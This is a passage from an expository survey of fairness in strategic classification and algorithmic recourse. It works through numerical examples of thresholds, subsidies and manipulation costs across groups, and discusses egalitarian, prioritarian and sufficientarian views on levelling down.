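Without a subsidy, the institution sets a shared threshold of 0.398. It classifies every disadvantaged applicant correctly but wrongly accepts advantaged applicants who start between 0.272 and 0.4. With the subsidy, it pays about 44 percent of disadvantaged applicants' costs and raises the threshold to 0.546. It now classifies every advantaged applicant correctly but wrongly rejects disadvantaged applicants who start between 0.3 and 0.348.

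A high threshold keeps out unqualified advantaged applicants, but without a subsidy it would also keep out many qualified disadvantaged ones. The subsidy lets more of them reach a high threshold, so the institution raises the threshold and misclassifies 2.4 percent of all applicants instead of 6.4 percent.

No applicant gains from the subsidy. A disadvantaged applicant who starts at 0.35 had a burden of 0.47 before the subsidy and has one of 0.99 afterward, because the higher threshold is so much further from where she starts. Advantaged applicants face the same higher threshold without a subsidy. The example implies the following burdens, after deducting the subsidy.

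| | No subsidy | With subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group, everyone | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Disadvantaged group, qualified members | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Advantaged group, everyone | 0.75 | 1.23 |
| Advantaged group, qualified members | 0 | 0.12 |

The disadvantaged group's average burden falls and the gap reverses when everyone is counted, although nobody in the group is better off. The burden falls only for people who start below about 0.245, and acceptance still costs them more than it is worth. Among qualified people, the disadvantaged group's average burden triples and the gap widens slightly. This example supports averaging burden over qualified people only, as Milli and colleagues do.

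Hu and colleagues prove that subsidies can leave both groups worse off, but not that they usually do. They also give examples with linear costs, and with an institution that counts a wrongful rejection as twice as bad as a wrongful acceptance. If the subsidy is a flat amount instead of a share of the cost, both groups can still be worse off on average, but some individuals may gain. In other cases, the institution and both groups would all prefer that nobody could manipulate.

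An institution can avoid the problem by not raising its threshold when it offers the subsidy. In the example, keeping the threshold at 0.398 and paying the same share of costs would lower the burden on qualified disadvantaged applicants from 0.07 to 0.04. But unqualified disadvantaged applicants who start as low as 0.232 would then find it worthwhile to reach the threshold. The share of applicants the institution misclassifies would rise to 9.8 percent, so an institution that cares only about its own mistakes wouldn't choose this.

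In *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020) consider a subsidy from society that leaves the classifier unchanged. In their example, a lender approves credit cards for people with above-average income. Both groups have the same average income, but the standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. The groups have equal approval and error rates, but rejected people average 0.8 below the cutoff in the first group and 1.6 below it in the second.

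The proposed subsidy gives 1.5 to everyone in the second group whose income is at least 1.5 below the cutoff. This doesn't get anyone approved, but it reduces the group's average distance from the cutoff to about 0.92 and the difference between the groups from 0.80 to 0.12. The paper describes the remaining effort as equal, which slightly overstates the result because the groups still differ. No other flat payment of this kind would narrow the difference further without changing who gets approved. The subsidy costs 0.34 per member of the group, and society, not the lender, pays it.

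### Equalizing the cost of recourse

In *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019) define recourse as a rejected person's distance from the decision boundary. During training, they penalize a classifier for differences between groups in this distance. The method targets cost only if distance is a good measure of it, and in their experiments every feature costs the same to change.

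Training proceeds in rounds because the penalty depends on whom the classifier rejects. Each round computes the penalty from the previous classifier's rejections and then fits a new classifier. For models that the institution can't modify directly, Gupta and colleagues estimate the distances and retrain with less weight on rejected people who are far from the boundary, which tends to move the boundary toward them.

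Gupta and colleagues' definition averages over rejected people only, the practice that Barrainkua and colleagues warn against. It can also require a lender to approve many more people than equal burdens would. In the credit-card example, if the lender keeps approving half of the group with the smaller spread, it could equalize burdens by approving 69 percent of the other group. To equalize the average distance among rejected people, it would have to approve about 96 percent. However, the training formula that Gupta and colleagues derive divides by the size of the whole group, so it penalizes differences in burden instead of the quantity they define.

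They tested the method on four credit and recidivism datasets. The table shows how much the method reduced the difference in average distance for support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin.

| Dataset | Linear classifier, training / test data | Polynomial classifier, training / test data |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 80% / 0% | 91% / 23% |
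| Credit card default | 52% / 29% | 51% / 50% |
| Recidivism | 84% / 16% | 99% / 23% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 90% / 9% | 100% / 55% |

Accuracy fell by no more than 1 percent, but most of the improvement on the training data didn't carry over to new people. An institution that checked only its training data would overestimate the improvement. The reweighting method reduced the difference on test data by between 14 and 100 percent and lowered accuracy by up to about 7 percent. Those test sets had only about 200 people each, so the individual figures are unreliable.

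The loss of accuracy can be much larger. When von Kügelgen and colleagues ran the method on simulated data with a linear boundary, it cut the difference in distance from 0.96 to 0.04, but accuracy fell from 86.5 to 68.1 percent. With a nonlinear boundary, accuracy fell only from 90.8 to 90.1 percent, though the initial difference was just 0.05. The small losses in the original experiments therefore may not hold for a simple classifier with a large gap to close.

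Von Kügelgen and colleagues also object to distance as a measure of cost, because changing one feature can change others. Someone who earns more will usually have more savings, so she doesn't need to raise each separately. They propose calculating the lowest-cost action with a causal model, which describes how the features affect one another. In a small study of the Adult data, with ten rejected people from each of eight groups, the choice of measure changed which groups were furthest apart. The largest difference was between older American men and older non-American women when measured by distance, but between older American women and older non-American women when measured by causal cost.

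They also suggest a stricter standard, under which a person's recourse should cost the same as it would have if she had belonged to another group. A classifier meets this standard if it uses only features that group membership doesn't affect, provided that group membership also doesn't change which actions are possible or what they cost. That proviso rules out cost disadvantage by assumption. In the simulations, restricting the features this way reduced accuracy on one dataset from 86.5 to 65.5 percent.

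Accuracy returned to 86.5 percent when the classifier could also use the hidden personal factors behind the excluded features. A real lender would have to infer those factors. But the average difference in causal cost between the groups was then 0.58, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary classifier. So treating each person as they would have been treated in the other group didn't equalize the groups' average costs.

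### Randomized and minimax classifiers

*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* aims to equalize costs between similar people, regardless of group. It proves that a fixed threshold cannot do this. Someone for whom reaching the threshold is just barely worthwhile bears a cost equal to the full value of acceptance, while someone with a slightly lower score doesn't try and bears no cost.

This result depends on measuring spending. When costs rise smoothly with distance, the second person's burden is only slightly higher than the first's, so a fixed threshold already gives similar people similar burdens.

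The paper's solution is to draw the threshold at random and limit how much probability can fall on any narrow range of scores. For example, if no score may receive more than 5 percent of the probability, the thresholds must cover at least 20 scores. A linear program then finds the most accurate distribution within the limit. The lender loses accuracy because it must sometimes use a threshold other than the most accurate one.

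Randomizing the threshold doesn't lower the average burden. For a group with an average score of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a cost of 1 per point, a fixed threshold of 50 imposes a burden of 4.0. If the lender instead draws thresholds evenly from 40 to 60 and tells applicants the result in advance, the average burden rises to 4.6, because the high thresholds increase the burden more than the low ones reduce it. The paper's extension to groups requires equal acceptance after manipulation but doesn't require the groups' average costs to match.

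Lv and colleagues argue that requiring similar decisions for similar people also changes how people manipulate, because applicants can imitate someone who was accepted. Their method trains a classifier to keep its decisions consistent despite such imitation, but it does not address the cost of imitating.

In *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024) minimize the highest error rate of any group after manipulation. They hope to help groups with fewer resources to adapt to a rule, but state that their fairness goal concerns outcomes, not costs. The distinction matters because an error can benefit the person classified.

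In the earlier example of a lender that anticipates manipulation, qualified people start at 50, and each point costs the advantaged group 0.05 and the disadvantaged group 0.10. If the groups are equally large, the most accurate shared threshold is 60. The lender's only mistake there is to accept unqualified people who make up 13.6 percent of the advantaged group. By the minimax standard, the advantaged group is therefore worse off.

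| | Most accurate threshold | Minimax, one threshold | Minimax, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 60 | 62.9 | 60 or 70 |
| Advantaged group's error rate | 13.6% | 11.5% | 9.7% |
| Disadvantaged group's error rate | 0% | 11.5% | 9.7% |
| Disadvantaged group's burden | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.35 |

To lower the highest error rate, the lender raises the threshold and begins rejecting qualified disadvantaged applicants. It can lower that rate further by drawing the threshold at random, setting it at 60 about 72 percent of the time and at 70 otherwise. It announces the drawn threshold before people respond, as in the randomized method of Diana and colleagues. Even then, the disadvantaged group's burden is about a quarter higher than under the most accurate threshold.

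## Which costs should count, and must they be equal?

Whether a lower threshold reduces a group's costs depends on how one measures them. Suppose a group's scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, raising a score by one point costs 1, and acceptance is worth 10. The table compares three thresholds. Utility is the value of acceptance minus the cost of getting it, and is zero for people who give up.

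| Threshold | 75 | 60 | 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without effort | 1% | 16% | 88% |
| Raise their scores | 6% | 34% | 10% |
| Give up | 93% | 50% | 1% |
| Burden | 25.0 | 10.8 | 0.6 |
| Spending | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Average utility | 0.3 | 3.2 | 9.5 |

When the lender lowers the threshold from 75 to 60, the group's burden falls by more than half, but its spending more than quadruples because more people find it worthwhile to try. Nobody is worse off. Someone who starts at 55, for example, used to give up and now pays 5 for a loan worth 10 to her. Spending is the same at thresholds of 75 and 38, so a group may spend little because nearly all its members qualify easily or because nearly all of them have given up.

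Utility ranks the three thresholds in the same order as burden, and the two are closely related. If V is the value of acceptance and b(x) is the burden on a person with score x, her utility is

$$u(x)=\max\{0,\ V-b(x)\}.$$

Utility therefore stops falling once the burden reaches the value of acceptance, but burden keeps rising. At a threshold of 75, people who give up account for 98 percent of the group's burden. Someone 40 points short adds twice as much as someone 20 points short, although neither gets a loan or spends anything. This is a reason to doubt that burden measures how badly a rule affects people.

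Milli and colleagues still prefer burden, because it doesn't depend on people responding optimally. It can also be calculated without knowing how much acceptance is worth. If a loan were worth 20 instead of 10, spending at the threshold of 75 would rise from 0.4 to 4.2, but the burden would stay at 25.0. Most of their conclusions hold for either measure.

Keswani and Celis define cost as what people spend, but their proofs use burden. They justify the switch by saying that moving to the threshold maximizes a person's utility, which is true only if acceptance is worth at least as much as it costs to get there. In their credit-score experiment it rarely would be, because their model values acceptance at 1 and each point costs 1, so no rational applicant would raise their score by more than one point. The gaps of up to 30 that they report can therefore only be gaps in burden.

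The choice of which costs to count affects the conclusions. Under a high shared threshold, so many disadvantaged people may give up that the advantaged group spends more on manipulation. Judged by spending alone, the advantaged group would then be the one that needs help.

### Do the costs of unqualified people count?

Suppose that, in the group from the table above, everyone who starts at 60 or above is qualified, and that manipulation doesn't change this.

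| Threshold | 75 | 70 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden on qualified people | 9.9 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Burden on unqualified people | 27.9 | 22.9 | 12.9 |
| Qualified people rejected in the end | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Unqualified people accepted in the end | 0% | 0% | 41% |

At a threshold of 70, the lender makes no mistakes, but acceptance costs qualified people 5.3 on average, more than half of what acceptance is worth. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that if a lender improves on the accuracy it would get from the threshold that ignores manipulation, the burden on qualified people rises.

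Milli and colleagues don't conclude that a lender should always ignore manipulation. In one of their examples, an aid organization uses a classifier to decide where to send help after a disaster. The people who qualify are those in need, and changing their features may cost them a great deal, which is a reason for a lenient rule. But resources are scarce, and successful manipulation by others diverts aid from people who need it. Milli and colleagues recommend a threshold between the two extremes.

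At a threshold of 60, qualified people spend nothing, and all the group's spending comes from unqualified people who start between 50 and 60. The rise in spending from 0.4 to 1.8 therefore adds no cost for anyone the lender wants to accept. Milli and colleagues leave out unqualified people's costs on the grounds that a loan can harm a borrower who defaults. That reason is weaker where acceptance would benefit an unqualified person, though someone else may then be harmed by the mistake.

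### Why should it be cheap to reverse a decision?

*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) starts from the fact that people make long plans. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. If the lender rejects her and she has no way to reverse the decision, the whole plan fails. So besides succeeding on one occasion, she needs to know in advance that if something goes wrong, she will be able to put it right.

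Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call recourse a "modally robust" good, a term based on the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit. Such a good provides a benefit both as things are and as they might have been. An honest person, for example, tells the truth even when lying would be to their advantage. Similarly, someone with recourse could reverse a harmful decision in many situations that may never arise. For readers who prefer to start from human dignity, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add the Kantian argument that dignity involves choosing one's own goals and directing one's own life, and that people need recourse to do either reliably.

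If this is right, burden leaves out part of what matters. An applicant who scores 61 when the threshold is 60 has no burden, but a single missed payment could put her below the threshold, and she may not have the money to raise her score again. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a Federal Reserve survey in which 46 percent of American adults could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. An average that counts the applicant's cost as zero leaves out this insecurity.

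Dependable recourse also requires stable rules. Milli and colleagues suggest that an institution could raise its threshold gradually as people learn how to manipulate, but that could be a serious problem for applicants. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a student who spends a year retaking courses to reach a grade cutoff, only to find that the university has raised it. They propose that an institution either indefinitely honor the requirements it gave a rejected person or state when they expire.

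### Recourse or gaming?

One objection is that lowering the cost of manipulation rewards gaming. If raising a score doesn't make someone more likely to repay, making the score easier to raise may only help people get loans they shouldn't have.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano answer that a feature may affect a decision when it shouldn't. An African American job seeker might change his name on his CV so that employers will take it seriously. The new name doesn't make him better at the job, but his old one should never have counted against him. Keswani and Celis give a similar example from social media, where Black activists reword inoffensive posts to get them past automated moderation. In both cases, manipulation corrects a mistake that the employer or the moderation system would otherwise make.

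Manipulation can correct a classification error or cause one. In the table above, everyone who manipulates at a threshold of 70 is qualified and would otherwise have been wrongly rejected, while everyone who manipulates at 60 is unqualified. The same change in features can therefore be recourse or gaming, depending on whether the person making it is qualified.

Keswani and Celis concede that lowering manipulation costs could lead to more gaming. They blame noisy features, which predict qualification only superficially, and argue that such features don't justify unequal costs, especially when they favor the majority. This is a good reply to the claim that unequal costs protect against gaming, because rich applicants can still game a rule easily when poor applicants can't.

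But the reply doesn't show that gaming should become cheaper for the disadvantaged group, because the institution could stop using the noisy feature instead. Milli and colleagues suggest that a university might drop a standardized test if it costs applicants hundreds of dollars and barely improves admissions decisions. This would remove the cost of the test for everyone, and with it the difference in that cost between groups. If the feature carries real information, though, dropping it will lead to more mistakes, and some of those mistakes may hurt qualified people.

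### Is the cost of improvement different?

Some effort makes a person more qualified. A student who studies for an exam may learn something useful, while one who pays to retake it and gets lucky does not. A measure that adds the hours of study to the exam fee treats the two costs alike, although only studying has a benefit beyond admission. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that a burden on qualified people may be acceptable if the same rule encourages unqualified people to improve.

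A gap in the cost of improvement can still do harm. If studying is harder for one group because its members work longer hours, they may miss out on the knowledge as well as the place. Keswani and Celis suggest combining their constraint with classifiers that reward improvement, so that all groups have an equal opportunity to improve.

Lowering the cost of manipulation might also lead some people to manipulate instead of improving. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh distinguish "affordable improvement" equilibria, in which some people improve and others manipulate, from "costly improvement" equilibria, in which people only manipulate. A lower manipulation cost could draw people away from improving only in the first kind, because nobody improves in the second.

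Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want recourse for people whom an institution has rejected correctly, such as someone who has defaulted on several loans. She needs a manageable way to become creditworthy. An easy way to only look creditworthy could leave her with another loan she can't repay. For someone who is already qualified, the relevant cost is the cost of getting the lender to recognize it. So it makes sense to average manipulation costs over qualified people only, and to measure separately what it costs unqualified people to improve.

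### Does recourse have to cost everyone the same?

Keswani and Celis cite Venkatasubramanian and Alfano in support of equalizing manipulation costs between groups. But the argument from planning supports the slightly different goal of giving each person a dependable way to reverse a harmful decision at a cost they can bear. If reversing a rejection costs members of one group 2 units and members of another 3, and everyone can easily bear the cost, people in both groups can still plan their lives.

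*From Explanation to Recommendation* likewise bases its ethical standards for recourse on the capability approach, a way of judging social arrangements by what people are really able to do and be. By this standard, a low average cost isn't enough if some people cannot take the recommended action. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention an undocumented immigrant who may be unable to open the savings account that would improve her score.

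They also consider the objection that recourse is a distraction, because disadvantaged people need it most often and have the least time and money to pursue it. On this view, society might do better to address the insecurity that makes rejection so damaging. They reply that society can do both, and that recourse already exists but is unequally distributed. A wealthy person can pay a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket, and a well-connected one can call in favors to get a job.

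These examples suggest a better argument for equal costs. A job that goes to the well-connected applicant "would otherwise have gone to someone else", as they put it. When people compete for a limited number of places, one person's easier access reduces another's chances, so differences in cost matter even if everyone's costs are low. The argument is weaker for a lender that can approve every creditworthy applicant.

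### Equal costs that help nobody

An institution that wants to equalize costs can do so in several ways. The table uses the earlier example of two groups with average scores of 60 and 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Each point costs 1, and acceptance is worth 10.

| Threshold, advantaged / disadvantaged | Burden, advantaged / disadvantaged | Accepted in the end, advantaged / disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|
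| 60 / 60 | 4.0 / 10.8 | 84% / 50% |
| 70 / 60 | 10.8 / 10.8 | 50% / 50% |
| 60 / 50 | 4.0 / 4.0 | 84% / 84% |
| 65.6 / 55.6 | 7.4 / 7.4 | 67% / 67% |

Moving from the first row to the second closes the burden gap but helps no applicant. The groups also have equal spending, equal utility and equal selection rates before and after manipulation. Any measure based only on the gap between groups therefore gives the second row the same score as the third, where the disadvantaged group's burden falls to 4.0 and nobody loses.

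Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that group-fairness methods often produce this kind of "levelling down". They attribute it to "strict egalitarianism by default", meaning that researchers measure only the gaps between groups and so can correct only those. They consider levelling down rarely justifiable in practice, because it harms people in the advantaged group unnecessarily and misses a chance to improve the position of the people the constraint was meant to help.

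Their objection covers only losses that aren't needed to help the disadvantaged group, so it doesn't apply to the last row of the table. Suppose a university has a fixed number of places and the two groups are the same size. Thresholds of 65.6 and 55.6 fill as many places as a shared threshold of 60. The advantaged group's burden rises from 4.0 to 7.4, but the places its members lose go to the disadvantaged group, whose burden falls from 10.8 to 7.4. Someone could still oppose this policy on other grounds.

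### Can egalitarians defend levelling down?

The philosophical debate about levelling down predates this literature. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian. "Telic" egalitarians believe inequality is bad in itself, while "deontic" egalitarians object to it only for some other moral reason, usually because it involves unjust treatment.

Telic egalitarians, who hold that inequality is bad in itself, have to accept that levelling down is an improvement in one respect. In Parfit's example, they would have to say it would be in one way better if the sighted lost their sight, even though the blind gained nothing. Many people find this absurd. In the lending case, a telic egalitarian would have to say that something good happened when the lender raised the advantaged group's threshold to 70.

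The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts this conclusion. Parfit quotes him as saying that a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one where everyone is, but that he wouldn't blind anybody, because "Equality is not all that matters." Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. An egalitarian like Temkin could say that thresholds of 70 and 60 are fairer than a shared threshold of 60 but worse overall.

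Parfit (2012) doesn't think a sensible overall verdict solves the problem. A moral theory also includes claims about which facts can make an outcome better or worse, and we should reject the theory if those claims are implausible. The dispute is therefore about whether an outcome can be better in any respect if it is better for no one. Telic egalitarians say it can, while most people who raise the objection find that hard to believe.

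Deontic egalitarians can avoid the objection. As Parfit explains, they may hold that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. This view fits lending well because the lender chooses the threshold. The disadvantaged group could ask for a threshold of 50 without having any reason to ask the lender to raise the other group's threshold.

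On this view, it is hard to decide how much of the inequality a lender is responsible for. Some deontic views hold that we need to correct only the inequalities we produce. A lender could say that it didn't cause the wage gap that makes debt harder for Black borrowers to repay. But it did choose to base its decisions on debt, and this choice turns a difference in wages into a difference in the cost of getting a loan. The strength of this objection probably depends on whether the lender had another rule that predicted repayment about as well.

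### Priority for the worse off

Parfit's Priority View holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Unlike egalitarianism, it concerns how badly off people are in absolute terms, not relative to others. Parfit compares the worse off to people high on a mountain, who would find it harder to breathe even if nobody were lower down.

A prioritarian therefore sees nothing good in raising the advantaged group's threshold to 70, and has a strong reason to lower the disadvantaged group's to 50. A utilitarian, who counts every benefit equally, also has a strong reason to lower it. At a shared threshold of 60, lowering a group's threshold by one point reduces the average burden by about 0.84 for the disadvantaged group but only 0.50 for the advantaged group, because fewer of the advantaged group's members are below the threshold.

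The two views lead to different conclusions in the university example. The average burden across both groups is about 7.4 before and after the change, so a utilitarian who counted only burdens would be almost indifferent. If groups are the right unit, a prioritarian would support the change, because the group with the higher burden gains about as much as the other group loses.

But moral claims usually belong to individuals. Under the shared threshold, an applicant with a score of 40 has a burden of 20, whichever group she belongs to. After the change, her burden rises to 25.6 if she is in the advantaged group and falls to 15.6 if she is in the disadvantaged group. Her original burden alone gives no reason to treat her differently by group.

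Parfit asks whether priority should go to people who are worse off over their whole lives, people who are worse off at the time, or people with the most urgent needs. Anyone who chooses the first answer can favor the disadvantaged applicant if discrimination has made the rest of her life harder. Group membership is only a rough guide to who is worse off over a lifetime, since some members of a disadvantaged group have had easier lives than some people outside it.

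### Enough for everyone

Sufficientarians hold that what matters is whether people have enough. For recourse, this means that everyone, or as many people as possible, should be able to bear the cost of getting accepted, and that differences among those who can bear it matter less or not at all.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose something close to this, although they argue from the needs of the least well off. They would limit how demanding an institution's recommendations to a rejected person may be. Their example is a would-be pilot with poor eyesight, whose only option might be risky surgery. Recommending the surgery could suggest that she has only herself to blame if she refuses. If the only option exceeds the limit, the institution would still tell her what it is, but warn her that it is probably too onerous. The institution could also count how often people's costs exceed the limit,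 as a sign of wider problems. Unlike burden, this count doesn't depend on how far above the limit a person's cost is.

Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest a similar constraint, a minimum rate that every group must reach. Suppose at least 80 percent of each group must be able to get accepted at a cost of no more than 10. In the example, the disadvantaged group's threshold then has to fall from 60 to 51.6. The advantaged group already meets the requirement at 60, so the constraint gives the lender no reason to raise that group's threshold. The burdens are 4.0 and 4.8, and a sufficientarian wouldn't object to the remaining gap.

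The result depends heavily on where the minimum is set. If the minimum required only that half of each group be able to afford acceptance, the original shared threshold of 60 would meet it, even with burdens of 4.0 and 10.8. An egalitarian would object to that threshold, and a prioritarian might too.

Levelling down can also return if the institution compares the groups' rates instead of setting a minimum. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that limiting the gap between groups in the share of people who have enough may lower that share in every group. In the lending example, thresholds of 70 and 60 equalize the share who can get accepted at a cost of 10 or less, but only by reducing it from 84 to 50 percent in the advantaged group.

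The same paper notes that "leveling up" doesn't specify what should be above the minimum, just as egalitarianism doesn't specify what should be equal. The choice affects people with higher costs most. Suppose each point costs the disadvantaged group 2 instead of 1. A threshold of 51.6 still selects 44 percent of the group before manipulation, so it would satisfy any minimum selection rate up to that level. But only 63 percent of the group could now get accepted at a cost of 10 or less. To bring that share back to 80 percent, the lender would have to lower the threshold to 46.6.
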